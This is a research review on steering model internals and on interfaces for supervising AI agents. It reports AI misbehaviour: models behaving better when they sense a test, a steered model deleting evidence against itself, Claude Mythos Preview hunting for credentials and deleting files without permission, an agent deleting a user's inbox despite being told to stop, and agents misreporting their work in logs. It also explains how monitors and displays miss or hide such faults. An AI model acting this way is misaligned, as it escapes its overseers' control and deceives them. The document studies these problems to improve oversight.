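Participants also used the controls to investigate the chatbot by changing one attribute, asking again and comparing the answers. Nearly half of them found biased responses this way. One man had requested a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives and got eight days after setting his status to low. Three people got more detailed answers with gender set to "male". Used this way, a control also helps with the gulf of evaluation, because users can test how an attribute affects the model's answers. Fixing an attribute at 100% is an extreme setting, though, so the test shows that the attribute can affect the answer, but not how much it does when the model is unsure of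 the attribute.

Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's assumptions (6.11 out of 7) and to have the control buttons (6.00). Five said unprompted that the buttons were simpler than typing their details. However, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether typing "I'm a man" would have corrected the answers just as well. Seven people worried about privacy, and five felt uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences, like the participant who felt judged by one of Bo and colleagues' chatbots.

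### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Safety researchers at AI companies also use controls in experiments. Models sometimes recognise a safety test and behave better because of it, so the results may be too favourable. Adding "This is not a test" to the prompt is a poor fix, because a tester might write the same thing. Internal steering can weaken the recognition without adding any text that might hint at a test.

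Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the report on testing that accompanied the model, describes such an experiment. The researchers used 100 invented scenarios in which the model, working as an agent, could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model said in over 80% of them that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved.

The researchers then chose 14 directions that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that called the scenario fictional and one that called it real. They steered the model against each direction in turn, at every token.

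All 14 changes made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios and usually in 5% or fewer. Steering with ten random features at the same strength reduced mentions less and caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model alone does not explain the result. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher rate than any of these, misbehaving in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

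In one scenario, the model learned that it had been sharing company techniques with students and could delete the files before a compliance check. Normally it refused to delete them, without mentioning a test. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model had refused partly because it recognized the test, even though it didn't say so. But the steered model also didn't discuss whether it should delete the files, so Anthropic considered that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

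The effect depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression led to misbehaviour in one or a few, and in a set about financial crimes it led to none. Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models, with changes to the directions, strengths and scenarios:

| Model | Effect of suppressing test recognition | Effect of unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Misbehaviour rose from 0 to at most 8–9% | No misbehaviour |
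| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Modest increase in simulated conversations | Similar but weaker |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Moderate increase, mostly in helping with misuse | Smaller or not significant |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Clear increase for one direction of three | Comparable or smaller |

Before releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training material that it suspected of making models more alert to tests. It concluded that test recognition affected this model's behaviour less. But random features had similar effects, so some of the remaining increase probably came from steering itself. For the 2026 models, the unrelated directions came from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

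Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports a steering strength of 0.01, a tenth of what the researchers had used on Mythos Preview. This may partly explain the weaker effects on Mythos 5. While reasoning, Mythos 5 often identified a problem but went ahead anyway. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may do more to make the model act on its concerns than to make it notice them.

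Nobody can fully check the results of these experiments, because nobody knows how Claude would have behaved if it had been certain that the situation was real. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* gets around this by training a model to behave differently in tests in known ways. For example, the model used type hints (optional notes in Python code) only during tests. A steering vector made it act as if it were in real use. This shows that the method can work, although a habit deliberately trained into a model may be easier to suppress than one that emerged by itself.

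### What the labels leave out

A direction's name is an interpretation made by a person or a program. One of Anthropic's directions contrasts an AI "undergoing testing" with one "having a conversation". Outside researchers found that this direction may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and Anthropic's experiments supported this. If a model steered with it agrees to a harmful request, the added friendliness could be the reason.

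Test awareness may also need to be divided into separate concepts. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, and distinguishes suspicion that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from suspicion that the user is testing its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. A control labelled "test awareness" could affect both kinds of suspicion, and an auditor wouldn't know which had changed the result.

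Other labels are accurate but could lead an overseer to expect the wrong effect from steering. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which an early version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, cut each one off just before that point, and had the model continue under steering. Directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration, paranoia, "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect.

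The readouts were consistent with the effects of steering. In sessions without steering, readings for positive emotions tended to be higher just before a destructive action than before a harmless pause to think. This makes it more likely that these directions influence the model's ordinary behaviour, not just its behaviour when someone adds them.

A control's effect may also reverse as it is turned up. In another session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. When the researchers turned down a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the model stopped searching and did the task by ordinary means. When they turned the feature up, the model also stopped searching, but it refused the task as unsafe. In some other sessions, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more common before a larger one led to refusals. Someone who tried only two settings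 could therefore misjudge which way to move the control.

### When gauges disagree

Internal readouts can detect signs that a model recognizes a test even when its output doesn't mention one. In simulated conversations with Mythos Preview, Anthropic found such signs in 7.6% of the model's turns, most of which didn't mention a test, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding sessions, seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs of test recognition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned being tested, and warns that monitoring their output would miss any recognition they act on without mentioning it.

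But different gauges for the same thing can give different readings. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three:

- **Probes** measured how strongly three directions related to testing and monitoring were present.
- **A natural language autoencoder**, a separate network that describes activations in words, produced descriptions for 300 tokens per conversation. Software counted how many mentioned a test.
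- **A follow-up question** asked the model how likely it was that the conversation had been a test.

All three methods gave higher readings for tests than for real use, and higher ones for scenarios that another model had rated as more suspicious, but their readings were only weakly correlated with each other. They disagreed most about tests built from real coding sessions, which the probes scored much like real use and the other two methods scored clearly higher.

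An auditor with only the probes might have concluded that these tests were too realistic for the model to recognize as tests. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the methods measured different kinds of recognition or whether some were inaccurate. A dashboard showing a single percentage would hide this uncertainty.

Combining a readout with a control can at least narrow down what a reading means. Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 was thinking about how its coding work would be graded during training. When the researchers steered against this, the model hedged less over minor decisions and made fewer remarks about its own good conduct, but the substance of its solutions changed little. So the direction they steered against seems to affect how the model presents its work, which a high reading alone could not have shown.

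### Keeping a model in character

*Persona vectors*, introduced in 2025, apply the same idea to character traits. A developer describes a trait in ordinary language, and software writes the contrasting examples and computes a steering vector from them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the vector as both a monitor and a control. The vector shows how strongly the trait is present, and with a negative steering strength it can suppress a trait that further training has accidentally strengthened.

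The developer has to think of the trait but doesn't have to collect examples, as with the sliders that DimSteer's users name themselves. A later project made ten vectors, one for each end of psychology's "Big Five" personality dimensions, and combined them to adjust several traits at once.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction inside a model linked to its usual character as a helpful assistant, rather than to a single trait. It finds that models can move away from this character, sometimes because users deliberately prompt them to, and sometimes gradually during certain ordinary conversations. An instruction at the start of a conversation to stay in character doesn't measure whether the model is still in character fifty messages later.

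A gauge and a control along such a direction could work together like a thermostat:

h' = h + max(0, m − h · u) u

Here u is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, and m is the lowest reading the developer will accept. If m is 5 and the reading falls to 3, the software adds 2 units of u to bring the reading back to 5. If the reading is 7, it adds nothing. A thermostat should disturb the model less than ordinary steering, which adds the direction whatever the reading is.

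The correction would also hide the drift from anyone who checked the reading afterwards, since the reading could never be below 5. To see the drift, an overseer would need a record of the reading before each correction. If the direction captured only part of what makes the assistant trustworthy, the reading could stay at 5 while the model's behaviour got worse in some other way.

### Models that notice the change

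Steering experiments are harder to interpret if the model can detect the steering. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added directions for known concepts to Claude models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. They sometimes said they did and correctly named the concept. According to *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines Lindsey's claim in open models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength.

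*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) found that models detected internal changes at moderate rates, with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when a model was acting in the assistant role it was trained for. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could often detect a change without being able to identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

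A safety test might become unreliable if the model merely notices that something is wrong. Suppose an auditor suppresses a model's recognition of tests, and the model detects the interference. It might conclude that only a tester would do this and behave especially well, so the auditor would underestimate the risk. *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* points out that detection doesn't prove the results are distorted, but the auditor has no way to know whether they are.

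It is unclear how often this happens in real audits. In the detection experiments, researchers asked the models directly about injected thoughts. The auditors at Anthropic didn't ask, and on Mythos 5 they used a low strength and steered against directions instead of adding a new concept. Comparing the results with steering along unrelated directions at the same strength helps to some extent, because a model that reacts to any interference should react to those too, but it wouldn't reveal a reaction to one particular change.

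### Who should be able to read, and who should be able to steer

At present, access depends mostly on who runs the model:

| | Can read the activations | Can steer |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own researchers | Yes | Yes |
| Outside researchers with an open-weight model | Yes | Yes |
| Outside auditors of a closed model | Only if the company allows it | Only if the company allows it |
| Developers and the public, through a closed model's ordinary interface | No | No |

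Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner on an open model because they needed access to its activations. Outside safety researchers have also chosen open models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B could separate test prompts from real ones, and *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes reading and steering test awareness in open-weight reasoning models. Bharadwaj describes work by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute that found newer open-weight models more often mention being tested, which makes them look safer than they are.

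Auditors have the best case for access to both readouts and controls. The results for Claude depended heavily on which directions Anthropic's researchers chose, how strongly they steered along them and which scenarios they used. An outside auditor can't tell from the published results whether a different direction would have revealed more. She would need to choose her own directions and run her own comparisons.

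The case for giving these readouts and controls to the general public is weaker than the case for giving them to auditors. Steering can weaken a model's safeguards, so a company has good reason to withhold unrestricted steering of a closed model. It could offer readouts more widely, since measuring activations doesn't change the model's behaviour, or provide a few controls that it has tested over a fixed range. TalkTuner's participants benefited from a display of four attributes and a few buttons, but their discomfort suggests that people should also be able to turn such a display off.

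Users also have an interest in knowing when someone else is steering the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it initially planned to make the model less effective on some requests about building highly capable AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the methods included steering vectors, and the company didn't notify the affected users. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* reports that Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours after strong criticism. Fable 5 now passes such requests to an Opus model and tells the user.

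Hidden steering and a visible switch to another model both restrict what users can do, but hidden steering also prevents them from judging the answer. A researcher who received poor code couldn't have known whether the task was too hard for Fable 5, her prompt was unclear, or the company had weakened the model. She might have spent hours rewriting a prompt that wasn't the problem. With a visible switch, she knows why the answer is different and can take the task elsewhere.

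## Interfaces built for supervising AI agents

Most people who supervise an AI agent see its messages, a record of its actions and the finished work, but can't read its activations. After a long task, there is too much material to read. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, one agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need ten hours to read 200,000 tokens, assuming three-quarters of a word per token.

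Judging the result can therefore take far more work than stating the goal. When the project manager adjusts an email, she can read the new version in half a minute. If she asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from her company's database, the request takes one sentence, but the agent may run hundreds of commands while she is in a meeting. The database may look fine afterwards even if the agent broke a rule during the task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and have to supervise agents while they run.

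*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving every step becomes impossible as agents' chains of actions grow longer. It recommends asking for human approval only at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that software developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result.

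### One instruction in four forms

Suppose the manager adds the rule "do not touch the billing tables, except in tests" to her request. The company has a production database with real customer data and a test copy that developers can safely damage.

In prose, the rule takes nine words and includes an exception, but it is ambiguous. "Touch" may or may not cover reading. "In tests" could mean the test copy, or any test the agent runs, even one that connects to the production database. Nothing stops the agent if it guesses wrong or ignores the rule. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

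An autonomy slider sets how much an agent may do without asking. At 3 of 5, the agent might read anything but ask before each change, and software can enforce this by holding every change until a manager approves it. But the slider can't set a separate rule for billing. At 3, the manager has to approve even harmless changes to a test copy, while at 4, if that means asking only before deletions, the agent can overwrite a real invoice without approval.

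A table of permissions can separate these cases:

| | Billing tables | Other tables |
|---|---|---|
| Read the production database | Ask | Allow |
| Change the production database | Never | Ask |
| Read the test copy | Allow | Allow |
| Change the test copy | Allow | Allow |

To fill in the grid, the manager also has to set a rule for reading, which her sentence didn't cover. Eight cells with three choices each allow 3⁸ = 6,561 different policies, while a slider with five positions allows five. The safest way to enforce "never" is to give the agent a database login that can't change the billing tables. If separate software checks the agent's commands instead, it has to recognise which ones affect billing, and these may include a script called "cleanup".

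An editable plan shows how the agent has understood the rule. The plan might be to merge the duplicates in the test copy, run the tests, and then merge them in the production customer table. Real invoices refer to customers by number, so the last step would affect billing. If the manager notices this, they can change the step before any work starts. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command. If the agent carries out the first step using the production database's address instead of the test copy's, the plan still looks correct.

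| Form | What it can express | What it can enforce | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | The rule, its exception and the reason for it | Nothing by itself | Nothing about how the agent understood it |
| Slider at 3 of 5 | A general level of caution | A pause before every change | Each change, when the agent asks |
| Permissions | Rules for each kind of table and action | A block, if the software identifies the action correctly | Which rules apply, and attempts to break them |
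| Editable plan | The order of the work and who does what | Only what separate software checks against the plan | The agent's interpretation, before it acts |

She can combine a sentence that explains the purpose, a restricted login that enforces the prohibition and a plan that exposes misunderstandings. Developers already combine instructions with other controls. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* quotes one developer as saying that, whatever instructions developers give, they "never know" how an agent will behave, so they try agents out in an isolated environment.

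### The case for autonomy sliders

Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, gave the best-known argument for autonomy sliders in his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*. He wants products that let people choose how much to delegate each time. According to Latent Space's notes on the talk, his examples include the code editor Cursor, which ranges from completing what a programmer is typing to an agent mode, and the search service Perplexity, which offers "search", "research" and "deep research".

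These sliders also set how much work a person has to check at once. A programmer can judge a completed line at a glance, but an agent may return changes to twenty files. Karpathy's other main point was that products should make the loop in which the model generates and the person verifies as fast as possible. *What's Software 3.0?*, a summary of the talk, mentions visual diffs, which mark what has changed, as a way to speed up checking.

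The argument is based on examples from products, not on an experiment. It is convincing for work that a diff can display, such as text or code. A diff of the agent's code would not show that running the code had changed an invoice, and it doesn't draw attention to a necessary line that the agent never wrote.

It is also unclear when to move the slider up. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approvals as an agent's measured performance shows it is reliable. People seem to rely on their impressions instead. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular user of AI described checking the work at first, then no longer thinking about it "once I know it is doing a good job".

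### When people write the permissions themselves

Yan tested whether people outside the software industry can protect themselves with permission rules. 113 Americans supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering invitations and booking a ride to the airport. Seven, including reading bank transactions and buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

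One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and left the rest for the participant to decide. People in the last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, reading private information, sending or publishing, and deleting.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
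| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" instead of letting the rule decide. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who had to review every action.

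Part of that difference comes from who saw the requests, since anyone who had chosen "never" for private information was not asked about it. But even counting automatic decisions, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules, so this can't be the whole explanation. Setting a rule may have made people feel that they had already been careful, but Yan's experiment doesn't test that.

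The 16 "never" rules stopped all 31 unrequested actions they covered. For the billing tables, this favours "never" over "ask" where the manager already knows she would refuse.

The result needs some caution because Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and that group's disadvantage compared with the model's review was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The money and messages were imaginary, and some participants may have welcomed the travel insurance that counted as an unrequested action.

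The simulation also assumed that software always correctly identifies which rule applies to an action. When Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 sort real tools into categories from their descriptions, it missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. Referring uncertain cases to the user lowered this to 11%. The model judged each tool as a whole, so a general tool for running database commands would get the same label whether a command changed an invoice or a postcode. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let developers write narrower rules, and Codex adds an operating-system sandbox that limits what its commands can access.

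### Editing a plan with the agent

Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) is a document editor that shows an agent's plan as a list of steps. Users can rewrite a step, assign it to themselves or the agent, run it, and correct its result before the next step begins. Sixteen researchers used Cocoa for one question from their own work and a chat window with a similar agent for another.

Participants rated Cocoa easier to steer than the comparison system (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3) and about equally useful and easy to use. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed with Cocoa. They spent 34% of the session only reading the agent's output, compared with 54% in the other system, and more of it correcting results.

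Participants may have read less because short steps made the output easier to check, or because they checked it less. Feng and colleagues didn't measure how many errors participants caught. Several participants used the steps as checkpoints, for example by removing unsuitable papers from a list before the agent summarised it. When seven of the participants used Cocoa for a further week, they kept more steps for themselves, especially those involving judgement or new ideas.

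Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (2025) applies plan editing to agents that use the web. Users can change the plan, take over the browser, and limit the agent to a list of approved websites. Developers label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent needs the user's approval before an upload, which is always irreversible, but not before scrolling. A click is possibly irreversible, so a second model determines whether it needs approval.

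The system completed 51.9% of 162 test tasks when it worked with a simulated user who had helpful information, up from 30.3% when it worked alone. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user was a language model with a human-written plan for solving each task, and the model supplied the final answer itself in 18% of them. The test shows that good advice helps an agent, but not that a person would notice when the agent needs it.

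In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 users to find out, using Magentic-UI, how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right figure.

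A plausible-looking plan can make errors harder to see. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of 248 people using agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights, found that plans that only seemed plausible led users to misplace their trust. Involving users worked well when the plan was good and they helped carry it out.

### Do supervisors catch more errors?

Until recently, most studies of such tools asked people whether they felt in control. Several experiments from 2026 measure which errors supervisors catch. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people Python programming tasks with a coding agent and planted faults in some of its work. Some faults made a check fail visibly, while others were silent because the faulty code passed the checks. The researchers also recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how their heart rate varied.

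Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident. A change to a real invoice during an otherwise successful clean-up would be a silent failure. Some participants ran general checks that could not have exposed the failure, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Pattie Maes, one of the researchers, argued for delegating to agents in her 1997 debates with Shneiderman.

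An interface could help people notice errors that would otherwise go unseen. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first asked 12 people to try three kinds of summary of an agent's work. Participants recognised only 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, the lowest rate, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, the highest. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who missed errors often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

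The team then added the list to Magentic-UI's record of steps and screenshots. A mark beside each requirement showed whether the agent had met it, and users could click to see the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this view and four with the ordinary record, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
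| Right answers wrongly rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper reports that overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new view. By the counts in the table, which are calculated from the paper's averages, the new view prevented two false alarms but did not help people catch any more errors. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with it, though this could be chance with so few participants. They were also more confident when they were wrong.

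In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and marks errors in red. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about ten runs, half with VibeTrace and half with the agent's ordinary log. They got 95% right with the diagram and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

In smaller studies, *AgentGUI* (2026) cut the time eight people needed to find information in a run, from 145 seconds to 90, with no sign that they became less accurate. Five users of *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) answered 21 of 25 questions correctly, but they all used the study's two interfaces in the same order, so practice may have helped.

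The tasks probably explain much of the difference between these results. People asked "Which step caused the failure?" already know that there is a failure and roughly what to look for. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had to decide whether anything was wrong, which is closer to a supervisor's job. VibeTrace's diagram also marks failed commands, which would not include the agent's estimate of a ticket price. Better displays clearly help people navigate an agent's work, but so far there is little evidence that they help people notice faults that aren't flagged.

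### Rewinding an agent or taking over

AGDebugger, described in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), saves the state of a team of agents before every message. A supervisor who spots a mistake halfway through a run can go back, edit a message and let the agents continue from there, keeping the good work done before the mistake.

Eight people had 30 minutes to correct a failed run by AI agents. In one of the two tasks, the agents had to find the 1977 Yankees player with the most walks and report his number of at bats. One participant rewrote a vague request as an instruction to sort the table by walks and read the first row. Participants made 24 edits, 14 of them to make an instruction more specific. Only two people got the right answer, and both had edited early messages. Later edits had less effect, possibly because the agents still had the earlier instructions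 in their input.

In a separate test, six people described what had gone wrong in failed runs equally well with and without the ability to rewind. Rewinding seems more useful for trying out a correction than for finding the mistake, though users couldn't always tell whether an edit had worked or the agents had behaved differently by chance.

Rewinding also restores only the agents. After a rewind, an agent may have no record of an email it sent, but the recipient still has it. If an agent has overwritten invoices in the production database, the company needs a backup to recover them.

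VibeTrace also lets users branch off from an earlier step. One user went back to the point before an agent started building an application and told it to settle the design first. On the new branch, the agent asked about design details. VibeTrace can also turn such corrections into written advice for later tasks. In a test with simulated corrections, this raised the share of programming tasks solved from 65% to 68%, or three more successes in 100 runs, and reduced the cost by 15.5%.

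A supervisor sometimes has to take over a task from the computer. Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez (1992) studied this handover in *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits*, testing 20 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, only two of whom were licensed pilots. Participants followed a moving target with a joystick while also classifying aircraft and missile sites as hostile or neutral. The computer took over the classifying whenever the target became hard to follow, and participants had to resume it when tracking became easier.

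The four versions of the classifying task varied two elements of Hutchins, Hollan and Norman's theory. A radar-like picture had a shorter semantic distance than a table of numbers, and touching a target gave more engagement than typing its number. Ballas and colleagues compared the first decision after the handover with the seventh, about a minute later:

| | Touchscreen | Keypad |
|---|---|---|
| **Radar-like picture** | Almost no slowdown at first | Clear slowdown at first |
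| **Table of numbers** | Clear slowdown at first | Slow both at first and later |

With full direct manipulation, people resumed the task almost as if they had never stopped. Those with the picture also felt more aware of the situation when the automation ended, and they noticed that activity picked up just before each handover. People with the table didn't notice this, although the table showed the same events at the same times.

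Only five people used each version, and across all decisions the four versions did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy. The touchscreen also interfered with the joystick task just after the handover, probably because both required aiming by hand. Still, the experiment measured how people took over a task, which the newer studies of VibeTrace and AgentGUI did not. A person may quickly answer questions about an agent's run and still need several minutes to take over the work.

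### Searching thousands of runs

Companies and safety evaluators often have to review thousands of runs, too many to read individually. Transluce's Docent uses language models to search transcripts for behaviour that a user describes in words. The manager's company could ask for every run in which an agent changed a billing table outside the test copy.

*Introducing Docent* describes what such searches found in standard tests of agents. In one hacking task, the agent had to download a program, but the test environment had no internet access. With access, the agent solved the task reliably. Someone who saw only the success rate would have mistaken a faulty test for a lack of skill. A search for "unintended shortcuts" in another set of tests found a task that the model had solved in a way the task's designers hadn't planned. In a third case, GPT-4o failed repeatedly and began to write nonsense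 about ["chestnut facts"](Transluce).

These case reports show that a search can find things nobody was looking for, but not how much it misses. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes the 2026 version of Docent, in which a model investigates a whole collection of runs and writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Readers can check those citations, but the citations don't lead them to violations the model overlooked. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, advises evaluators to read at least a few transcripts themselves. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains that CAISI, its American counterpart, also uses AI to search transcripts for cheating.

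### When the supervised agent builds the display

A supervisor can now ask a model to build a tool for her task, much as Claude Design makes sliders for a particular layout. Until recently, she had to use whatever tool someone had already built. Ting Yan, who wrote the permissions study alone, built its simulated supervision screens with help from Claude Code and Codex. A manager could ask for a page that lists every database table an agent has changed, with the billing tables at the top.

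The agent doing the work is the easiest model to use to generate the display, since it already has the details of the task, but the same misunderstanding can then affect both the work and the display. Suppose the agent assumes that billing tables are those whose names start with "billing", but the real invoices are in a table called "ledger". If it changes the ledger, its page will show no changes to billing tables. The agent has not tried to deceive anyone, since the page matches its understanding of the rule.

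In a hypothetical example, an agent misunderstands its instructions in 50 of 1,000 tasks. If an independent display exposes 90% of those mistakes, five go unnoticed. If the agent's own display repeats most of the misunderstandings and exposes only 10%, 45 go unnoticed. An agent that had learned to hide its mistakes could leave even more unnoticed.

None of the experiments described here tested a display that the supervised agent had built. The closest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose display showed a green check mark for each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was wrong. The researchers suspect that these marks contributed to the misplaced confidence, though they didn't test the marks separately. In their earlier study, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items added to a restaurant order, when the browser had added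 only two.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

One remedy is to build displays from *fixed components*, where developers write and test a few panels, such as a list of changed tables, and the model may only choose and arrange them. The model could still leave out the panel that matters, so the list of changed tables would have to be compulsory. In the map-editing study, a fixed list of edits kept a model from breaking the map, but that tool wasn't for supervising an agent. Docent partly follows this approach, as Transluce's documentation separates database queries, which give the same result every time, from steps in which a model reads and judges transcripts.

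Another is to use *independent data*, which the agent can't write or edit. The manager's page could read the database's own log of changes instead of the agent's summary, and would then list the ledger. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) catalogues failures reported by users, including agents misrepresenting what they did, and proposes screenshots and short video replays as evidence. The 12 developers interviewed for VibeTrace also distrusted agents' summaries and preferred recorded actions. VibeTrace uses such records, but its experiment compared two ways of displaying a run, so it doesn't show how much independent data helps. Readings from inside the model could be another source where a company gives access to them.

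A supervisor can also check the interface itself by planting violations. A tester might change a few invoices in a copy of the database, under the same rules as the real one, and see whether the page reports the changes. Yan did a check of this kind on the model that sorts tools and found that a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools. Dissanayake and colleagues tested people in the same way, by planting silent faults.

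Such checks, like the tests for rare improper refunds, need many cases. If a page reports all 20 planted violations, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The violations should also vary in kind, because even 300 changes to tables whose names start with "billing" would never reveal the problem with the ledger.
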